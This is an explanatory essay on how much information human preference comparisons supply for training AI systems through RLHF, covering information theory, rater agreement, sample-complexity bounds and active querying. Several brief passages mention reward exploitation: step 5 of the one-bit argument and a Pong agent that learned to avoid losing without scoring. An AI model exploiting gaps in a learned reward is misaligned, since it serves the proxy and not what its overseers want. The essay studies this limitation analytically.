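# How much pairwise preference comparisons can tell an AI system about human values

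## What is a preference comparison, and what is the one-bit argument?

A preference comparison is a judgment that one of two options is better than the other. Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare their models' answers and then train the models on the results, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method makes use of the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could neither write the better one nor explain what makes it better. Leading developers still collect these judgments. For example, the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do to help improve the company's models.

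A comparison has only two possible results, while what people value seems to have a great many parts. This raises the worry that an AI system could not learn what people value from any realistic number of comparisons. The one-bit argument is a fairly precise version of this worry, and stating it requires some knowledge of how the training works and a little information theory.

### One comparison, followed through training

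Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text from large amounts of it. Developers usually train the base model first on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers each stage.

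A comparison can be as ordinary as choosing between two poems. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert gives two leading models of February 2025 the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One poem rhymes steadily and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the animal's supposed three-second memory. Suppose a rater picks the second poem. She may have liked the joke, grown tired of neat rhymes, or found the ocean line sentimental. The dataset keeps only the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem, not her reason for choosing.

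Some interfaces also ask the rater to mark how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, developers commonly reduce this mark to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model. This discards the strength of the preference, a limitation of comparisons that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The record also doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good by an absolute standard, because "chosen" only means better than the one alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

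A reward model turns many such records into a scoring rule. It is normally a language model itself, with its last layer altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

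$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the memory poem scores 3 and the ocean poem scores 2, the gap is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers the memory poem is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$ over the dataset.

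The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 predict the same choices as 3 and 2, so, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. The formula also makes a substantive assumption about people. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the formula requires raters to prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may choose differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, which can remain wrong however much data there is. In their simulation, after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when choices broke the formula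 and 2.8 points when choices obeyed it.

In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them without human raters, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game that awards points. The raters' earlier choices therefore govern answers that nobody has compared, through a single number for each answer. In Lambert's list, that number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but they use the same human choices.

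### Bits, entropy and priors

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 8 and another tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Before the first question the guesser has a prior, a probability for each hypothesis. If she has no reason to favour any number, the prior is one eighth for each. The question "Is it above 4?" splits the possibilities in half, and its answer carries one bit, which is by definition the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Three such questions find the number, so she started with three bits of uncertainty. Entropy, the general measure of uncertainty, gives the same figure:

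$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3 \text{ bits}.$$

"Is it 8?" is a poorer opening question. One time in eight the answer is yes, and no uncertainty remains. Seven times in eight the answer is no, which leaves seven numbers and an entropy of $\log_2 7$, about 2.81 bits. On average 2.46 bits remain, so the question removes about 0.54 bits. This average reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the number. It cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most one bit when the answer has two possible values. The one-bit limit applies only to the average, since a yes here removes all three bits.

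The prior matters as much as the question. If the guesser knows that her opponent picks 8 half of the time and the other numbers equally often, the answer to "Is it 8?" now gives her a full bit. Her total uncertainty before she asks anything also drops to 2.4 bits.

The same definitions apply if we replace the secret number with a person's values and the question with a pair of options. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) apply them to robots in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. They treat a person's reward as a weighted sum of features of the robot's motion, and look for the pair of motions whose comparison would have the highest mutual information with the unknown weights.

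In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says one token can reveal at most about 16 bits, because it is one choice out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A rater who reads two whole poems and clicks on one supplies at most one bit, about a sixteenth as much.

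### The argument in five steps

With these terms the one-bit argument runs as follows.

1. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit about the rater's values.
2. Human values have many dimensions, meaning respects in which options can differ and about which people care, with weights that can vary independently.
3. Any dataset of comparisons is finite, so its information budget (the total number of bits about values that it can supply) is at most the number of comparisons in it.
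4. Much about human values therefore stays undetermined: quite different sets of values fit the recorded choices equally well.
5. A system that optimises hard for a reward fitted to those choices may exploit whatever they left undetermined.

The first premise is standard in robotics. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental limitation that each comparison gives "at most 1 bit of information", and credit the observation to a 2019 paper by Bıyık and others. For language models, Lambert comes close to steps 2 to 4 in describing preference data as "sparse in count relative to the complexity" of what it represents. The data is sparse partly because it is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as small.

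Premises 1 to 3 do not yield step 4 by themselves. Write $H(V)$ for the entropy of the learner's prior over values. Each of $N$ comparisons removes at most one bit on average (and less if raters make mistakes), so

$$H(V \mid \text{answers}) \ \ge\ H(V) - N.$$

The inequality guarantees leftover uncertainty only if $H(V)$ is larger than $N$. Twenty well-chosen questions with reliable answers can single out one hypothesis among $2^{20}$, a little over a million, so having a huge number of possible value systems does not by itself make the right one impossible to identify. Small numbers of comparisons have also been enough for some tasks in practice. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from "around 900 individual bits of feedback", according to the forum post *compendium of problems with rlhf*. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less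 elegant flip.

Human values presumably take more information to specify than a backflip does. How much more depends on what "many dimensions" means in premise 2, and people use "dimensions" in at least three ways when discussing this question.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

In reward learning, "dimension" often means the number of weights on attributes that the learner can already measure. Yang and colleagues built simulated users of this kind. In one test environment, a user's values were five weights, on the height of the robot's arm, its speed, its distance from a bottle, its distance from a cube, and how well it lifted the cube. Finding one weight to one part in 1,024 takes ten bits if all the levels are equally likely beforehand, so five independent weights take 50 bits and a thousand take 10,000. This meaning of "dimension" bears directly on premise 2, and it makes the $H(V)$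 behind step 4 grow in proportion to the number of weights. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses "dimension" in this sense when it compares values with 10 features to values with 1,000 and concludes that an AI system could feasibly learn only the simpler kind.

We can also count the axes along which people, or their recorded choices, vary. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses 18,319 conversations, filtered from 33,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For each pair of answers, a language model lists preferences that could explain the visitor's choice, such as a liking for concise responses. The researchers then look for a small set of preferences that represents all the ones listed.

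A count like this can be low even when the number of weights is high. For example, nearly everyone objects to a recipe that would poison the cook, and that objection may have an enormous weight. But because people agree about it, it produces no axis of disagreement, and if no pair in the dataset contains such a recipe, it produces no variation in the choices either. The number of axes is therefore indirect evidence for premise 2. It bears more closely on premise 3, because it describes what a particular dataset covers, and more comparisons of the same kind would leave the same gaps.

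A third meaning of "dimension" is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something to a learner with given prior knowledge. Honesty may need only one weight, but a learner must also know what counts as honest when someone tells a white lie, quotes a source selectively or keeps a confidence. Commenters on the *Bottleneck* post disagreed over a case where the number of weights and the description length differ. The post's calculation counts feature weights, and part of its evidence that the count is small comes from studies in which a few directions in a model's internal activity account for most of the variation in preferences. One commenter supported the post with similar findings about good and bad behaviour in language models. Another objected that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could convey elephants to an alien who had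 never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works in the model because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

The reply accepted much of this and proposed a ceiling on the description length of goodness, arguing that some models with 8 billion parameters, which fit in about 8 gigabytes, contain a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else they know. That ceiling is 64 billion bits, while the filtered Chatbot Arena choices could supply at most 18,319, so it does little to settle whether such choices supply enough information. Description length affects premise 2 by changing the size of each dimension, and it makes step 4 depend on the learner's prior. Specifying honesty could take all the available bits if the learner has no concept of it, whereas a learner that already has the concept needs only enough bits to pick it out and weigh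 it.

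## How much information does one comparison carry?

However many bits a learner needs, it gets at most one from each comparison on average, and usually a good deal less. To see where the rest goes, write $V$ for the rater's values and $a$ for her answer. Their mutual information equals

$$I(V;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid V),$$

which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the rater's values. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses this form to pick questions for a learner, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply it to people who teach robots by comparing motions. The first term is at most one bit and the second cannot be negative, so a full bit requires a question whose answer the learner cannot predict at all and about which the rater has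 no doubt.

Either term can make a comparison uninformative. If one of two recipes would poison the cook, the learner already knows which one the rater will reject, so the first term is close to zero. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the other problem with a household robot that picks up plates and must learn how fast to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but she can't tell the two speeds apart, so her answer is random. Both terms equal one bit, so the robot learns nothing. A popular method of the time for choosing questions scored such a pair as highly as one the user could answer with certainty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing her two identical motions would achieve the best possible score under that method.

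Most comparisons fall in between. Suppose the learner knows that two poems are one point apart in the Bradley-Terry model but has no idea which is better. The rater's answer then has one bit of entropy. She picks the better poem only 73% of the time, so even someone who knew her values would have 0.84 bits of uncertainty about her answer, and the comparison supplies the remaining 0.16 bits. A gap of three points would give 0.72 bits. A gap of a tenth of a point would give about 0.002 bits, and the learner would need more than 500 such comparisons to gain one bit.

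### What rater agreement implies

Real datasets don't come with known gaps, but we can estimate the loss from how often raters agree. Call a rater's answer right if it matches the values that the developer wants to learn, and let $q$ be the probability that she is right. On an evenly balanced question her answer supplies at most

$$1 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

There is no answer key, so $q$ can't be measured directly. But if two raters are equally accurate and err independently, the chance that they agree is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, because they are either both right or both wrong. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a $q$ of about 0.84, and each label carries about 0.36 bits. At 63% agreement, $q$ is about 0.76 and each label carries about 0.20 bits. The share of information lost is much larger than the error rate because the learner doesn't know which labels are wrong.

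These two rates come from well-known 2022 datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, which would imply 0.44 bits. The 63% is from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It fits the calculation less well because it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 examples, not between two crowdworkers. The two groups may not have been equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' $q$ would be 0.63 and their labels would carry only 0.05 bits.

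Agreement rates vary with the task and the rater. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, but agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85%. Crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time.

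| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% | 0.35 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 0.36 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.20 |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | 0.18 |
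| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | Study participants with each other | 56% | 0.09 |

Raters can often disagree even when they are experts and take their time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, some made by AI models and some by people. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 70.8% of the time. That score gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other doesn't, so it can't be converted to bits in the same way. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. This suggests that comparisons carry less information as models improve, unless raters get better at telling good answers apart.

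Reported agreement is much higher in some recent datasets, but it is measured differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, has a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so 0.89 doesn't mean 89% agreement. Quality control also affects these figures. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, warn against comparing agreement percentages across studies. They had people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. For written answers, one person's scores had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and averaging the scores of about nine people raised it to 0.74.

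### When disagreement is not error

The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate, and that the learner initially considers both answers equally likely. Real comparisons break all of these assumptions, so the calculation can overestimate or underestimate how much information a comparison carries.

Raters can make the same mistakes, for example. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Two raters who never click the link will agree and both be wrong, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Raters would also almost always agree about the poisonous recipe, and the formula would assign each label nearly a full bit even though the learner gained nothing. The formula can also give too low an estimate when some questions are clearer than others.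 If raters agree 96% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, average agreement is still 73%, but each label carries about 0.43 bits on average, provided the learner can tell the clear pairs from the toss-ups.

The assumption of a single right answer matters most. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes it as a common abstraction, in which there is one stable probability that people prefer a given answer and disagreement is noise around it. But suppose no rater makes mistakes, and 84% of people really prefer one answer while 16% really prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree 73% of the time, as before. A label still carries about 0.36 bits about what the majority prefers. The other 0.64 bits, which the noise calculation treats as error, are information about which group the rater belongs to. A reward model can use them only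 if the dataset records which rater gave each label.

There is good evidence that much disagreement is of this kind, or at least isn't random error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in preference datasets by cause and traced most to factors such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately. The rise is consistent with crowdworkers having weighed helpfulness against safety differently from one another, though narrower questions may also just be easier.

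Other labels may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave different answers when asked again. In one analysis, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

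An even split is especially hard to interpret, because it may mean that the two answers are about equally good or that raters didn't look closely enough to find the difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) advises being particularly suspicious of even splits on pairs that matter for safety, where the harmful part of an answer may be hard to spot. More labels from equally inattentive raters won't necessarily help, because in the paper's analysis, the total information that raters attend to limits learning.

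### Why the bits do not add up

Even if the figure for one label is reliable, multiplying it by the number of labels gives only an upper limit on the total information. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons. At 0.20 bits each, these would provide about 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes, if no answer repeated information from the others.

Adding up the bits in each label most clearly overstates the total when several raters answer the same question. Suppose three raters independently answer one balanced question, and each is right 84% of the time. At 0.36 bits per label, the sum is almost 1.1 bits, but a question with two possible answers can hold at most one bit. The raters are unanimous about 60% of the time, and the learner can then be over 99% sure of the answer. Otherwise they split two to one, and the majority is right 84% of the time, the same as a single rater. On average,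 the three labels together supply about 0.71 bits. The extra labels still help somewhat. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Questions that merely resemble each other overlap in the same way. If the user of the household robot has said that it should move slowly near plates, her answer about bowls is fairly predictable. The information in two answers is

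$$I(V;a_1,a_2) = I(V;a_1) + I(V;a_2 \mid a_1),$$

where the last term is what the second answer adds for a learner who has already seen the first. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes an earlier way of picking a whole batch of questions, which scores the batch by adding up the information in each answer taken alone. This counts twice whatever the answers have in common, and can fill a batch with near-copies of one good question.

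Comparisons taken from the same ranking are partly redundant. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

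### The backflip and its 900 comparisons

The simulated backflip is a useful test of these ideas because people often cite it to show how much a system can learn from a few bits. The 900-bit figure comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment in detail. The robot was Hopper, a one-legged figure in a physics simulator, which began by moving at random. The researchers acted as raters. They watched pairs of clips, each about a second and a half long, and chose the one that came closer to a backflip.

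A small neural network learned from their choices to score the robot's motion at each moment, and the Bradley-Terry model used each clip's total score to predict which clip they would choose. The network had two layers of 64 units and was trained from scratch, without a pretrained language model, so it started with no concept of a flip. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted Hopper's movements to raise the predicted score, and the new movements supplied new clips. About a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained robot. The rest were collected during training, mostly on pairs where several copies of the scoring network disagreed. After 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, Hopper could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

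Collecting comparisons during training improved the results. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning in tests on other tasks, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the network sometimes learned only part of the goal from the early clips, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

The "900 bits" figure counts answers, so for plain choices between two clips it is the maximum information they could have carried. The researchers' model of the rater assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of those would be right by luck, which makes $q$ at most 0.95 and lowers the maximum to about 640 bits. Predictable and repetitive pairs would lower it further, and many early clips of a flailing robot presumably gave the raters little to choose between. (Raters could also answer "tie", which would raise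 the maximum for a query above one bit, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.) The paper's Atari experiments give a rough practical measure of the loss. A set of human labels often worked about as well as a set 40% smaller from a program that always chose correctly according to the game's score. Possible causes include human error, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven speeds at which they worked.

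A backflip can be taught with far fewer than 900 bits. The method in *PEBBLE* (2021) taught Hopper one with 50 queries, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip from 300 queries, where a learner that scored each moment separately failed. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the learner and on what it can find out by other means. In the 2017 experiment, Hopper also had about 70 hours of simulated practice, which taught it how to move its body, so the comparisons only had to convey which movements the raters wanted.

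The raters' goal was also simple. They agreed on it, could see within seconds which clip was closer to it, and didn't have to weigh it against anything else. OpenAI's handwritten reward function for the same flip fits on one line. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and two other quantities, all computed from the simulator's readings and the robot's actions. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred noisy bits can pick out a goal this simple, even for a learner with almost no prior knowledge. It gives no estimate of how many bits are needed for values that nobody knows how to write down in terms of things a simulator can measure.

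## How many comparisons does it take to learn many value dimensions?

OpenAI's researchers could write their backflip reward in one line because they could list the quantities that mattered. Suppose someone could also list the $d$ attributes that matter for human values, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, and that a learner could measure them in any answer. Suppose also that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of those attributes. The learner then only has to find the weights. This is the most favourable case for comparisons, and it is simple enough that we can count the bits.

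Doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves every preference as it was. Only the direction of the list of weights matters, and $d-1$ numbers fix a direction. Let $e$ be the largest error we will accept in that direction, measured as an angle in radians. Roughly $(1/e)^{d-1}$ directions are far enough apart to count as different, so singling one out takes about

$$(d-1)\,\log_2(1/e)\ \text{bits}.$$

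An $e$ of 0.1 is about six degrees. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, a learner that is off by this much picks the wrong option in about 3% of pairs. The table divides the bits needed by 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label, the range implied by agreement rates in the 2022 datasets.

| Attributes | Bits needed, $e$ = 0.1 | Labels needed, $e$ = 0.1 | Bits needed, $e$ = 0.01 |
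|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 80 to 150 | 60 |
| 100 | 330 | 910 to 1,600 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 9,200 to 17,000 | 6,600 |

Bai and colleagues' dataset has roughly ten times as many labels as the largest label count in the table. So having a thousand value dimensions doesn't by itself prevent a system from learning values from comparisons, provided that the system knows what the dimensions are and that they simply add up. The *Bottleneck* post rules out learning values with 1,000 features, but going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the bits needed by about 110, which is a large increase but still feasible. If values can't be learned from comparisons, one of the favourable assumptions must be false.

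### Random pairs and noisy raters

The label counts in the table are minimums, because they assume that every comparison is a fresh and evenly balanced question. Passive querying, where someone fixes the pairs in advance, gives no such assurance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a sample complexity for this case, meaning the number of comparisons that it takes to reach a stated accuracy. They assume a linear reward on $d$ known attributes, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a learner that fits the weights to the recorded choices in the usual way. If the pairs vary in every attribute, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error after $n$ comparisons is at most

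$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is at most a quarter and shrinks as the range of possible scores widens. If we set the error to $e$ and solve for $n$, the number of comparisons grows roughly as $d/e^2$. For a thousand attributes and an $e$ of 0.1, $d/e^2$ is 100,000, and the constants can make the number of comparisons many times larger. Reducing $e$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies $d/e^2$ by a hundred, even though it only doubles the bits in the table.

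The two calculations differ because random pairs become less informative as the learner improves. It can soon predict most answers, and when it can't, the two options are usually so close that the rater is nearly guessing too. A better statistical method would not solve this problem. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) reports that a squared error proportional to $d/n$ is the best that any method can guarantee in general.

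The bound also depends on what the pairs cover. It limits the typical error in the predicted gap between two options, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If no pair differs in warmth, a learner can be completely wrong about the weight on warmth without increasing this average. To show that an assistant trained on the learned weights will choose good answers, Zhu and colleagues also need the comparisons to cover the attributes of the answers that the best possible assistant would give.

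Even that is enough only for a cautious learner, meaning one that lowers its scores for options the data rarely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated score falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it sees. In the same example, the cautious learner's shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

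Fewer comparisons are needed if most attributes don't matter. Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses a phone by its price, camera and interface, and hardly cares where it was made. If only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, the best achievable squared error falls to the order of $k\log(d/k)/n$, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which $k$ they are. Finding out which 10 of 1,000 attributes matter takes about 78 bits, and finding their weights takes another 30, for a total of about 108 bits instead of 3,300. The assumption that few attributes matter seems reasonable for one kind of choice, but it is less plausible for a person's values as a whole, because choosing a phone and comforting a friend involve different attributes.

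### When attributes interact

A sum of fixed weights can't represent cases where the value of one attribute depends on another. For example, a joke may improve a birthday message but ruin a letter of condolence. We can keep the linear formula by giving each pair of attributes its own weight, but 1,000 attributes form 499,500 pairs. With the original weights, that makes about 500,000 coefficients. Determining them at an $e$ of 0.1 takes 1.7 million bits, or 4.6 to 8.3 million labels, which is at least 28 times as many as Bai and colleagues collected. For random comparison pairs, $d/e^2$ rises to 50 million. Three-way interactions would add another 166 million coefficients.

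Economists face the same problem when they model how shoppers value bundles of goods, since a printer is worth little without ink. Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how well a learner can predict which of two bundles a shopper prefers, assuming the shopper never makes a mistake. With $n$ goods of which up to $k$ interact at a time, about $n^k/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the shopper's choices.

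Fewer comparisons are enough if the shopper's values have diminishing returns, so that each good adds less the more she already has. The number then grows only in proportion to $n$, but the guarantee covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the other, a factor of about 32 for 1,000 goods. Balcan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can reduce this factor much below the cube root of $n$.

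At the far extreme, values might have no structure. Thirty yes-or-no attributes have $2^{30}$ combinations, a little over a billion, and an arbitrary value function is a table with a separate entry for each. If the entries were independent, learning whether each combination is acceptable would take about a billion bits, and ranking them all would take about 31 billion. Each comparison would give the learner information only about the two combinations in it. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin prove a bound that covers both extremes. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with the square of a measure of how complex the possible rewards are. This measure is about $d$ for linear rewards and about the number of entries for a table.

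A thousand value dimensions can be learnable if they combine as a weighted sum, while thirty can require too many comparisons if every combination has its own entry in a table. Nobody's values can literally be such a table, because nobody has considered a billion combinations one by one, so people must judge new cases by some more compact rule. But that rule need not be a weighted sum, and a learner that assumes the wrong kind of rule can keep making errors that more data won't remove.

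### Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers

A learner that chooses its questions can do better than one that receives random pairs. In active querying, it bases each comparison on earlier answers, so it can keep halving the possibilities, as in the number-guessing game. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, describe a learner that does this for one weight at a time. It constructs two options that a person would value equally if her weight were in the middle of the remaining range, so her answer shows which half contains the real weight. If she never makes a mistake, finding all the weights to within a distance $e$ takes on the order of $d\log(\sqrt{d}/e)$ questions, not far above the minimum from counting bits. Making $e$ ten times smaller adds three or four questions per attribute.

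Active querying can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank a fixed set of items. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, suppose that each item has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions, and that a person ranks items by how close they are to her ideal point. They compare this to an eye test, in which a doctor finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, presumably because the doctor understands how prescriptions relate to one another.

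Finding the right order of 100 items normally takes about 525 bits. If the items lie on a plane and a person ranks them by distance from a point, only about 12 million orders are possible, and 24 bits are enough. For $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, the minimum number of comparisons grows as $2d\log_2 n$. Jamieson and Nowak's method comes close to this minimum by adding items in random order and requesting a comparison only if earlier answers don't settle it. Once $k$ items are placed, the chance that earlier answers don't settle a given comparison with the next item is roughly proportional to $d/k^2$. There are $k$ such comparisons, so the next item needs about $d/k$ questions, and the total grows as $d\log n$. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

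With random pairs, by contrast, the learner needs almost all of the 4,950 possible comparisons. Even when the items lie on a plane, a random half of the comparisons gives at most a one in four chance of fixing the order. The gap is partly due to the goal of an exact ranking, which requires ordering items that are almost tied. Real judgments are also messier than the simulations. Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. In two dimensions it used 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of them wrong, compared with 23% for a model fitted to all the judgments.

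Halving works best when people can tell close options apart, because the options it compares get closer and closer. A Bradley-Terry rater answers such close comparisons almost at random. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of repeats grows as $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer at the finest distinction the learner has to settle. In their set-up, scores run only from 0 to 1, so raters are very noisy. With ten attributes and an $e$ of 0.1, a Bradley-Terry rater would have a $p$ of about 50.8%, and the learner would need tens of thousands of repeats. Putting the logistic function into the formula shows that the number of repeats grows roughly as $d/e^2$, which removes much of the advantage over random pairs. Repeating also fails if one person gives the same wrong answer every time, which Jamieson and Nowak note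 can happen.

A practical method therefore has to balance how much an answer would tell the learner against how reliably people can give it. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, work out this balance for a learner trying to find someone's ideal point, such as her favourite shade of blue. The two options should differ along the direction in which the learner is most uncertain and lie on either side of its best guess, so that both answers are equally likely. They should also be a moderate distance apart, because Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people struggle to compare options that are nearly identical or have too little in common.

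### Savings for language models

A developer can have a language model write many answers to a prompt, then ask raters to compare the most useful pair. Recent experiments differ on how many comparisons this saves. The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a language model with 9 billion parameters. They added 100 small scoring networks to the reward model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater received the pair for which the networks' predictions of the rater's choice differed most. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The method would pair "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

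With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion, but they get that figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data. The choices came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model trained on real human choices, which followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Some of the tenfold reduction came from repeatedly updating the model and comparing its latest answers, while the standard system collected all its comparisons on the original model's answers. A version that updated the model in this way but picked pairs at random also did much better than the standard system.

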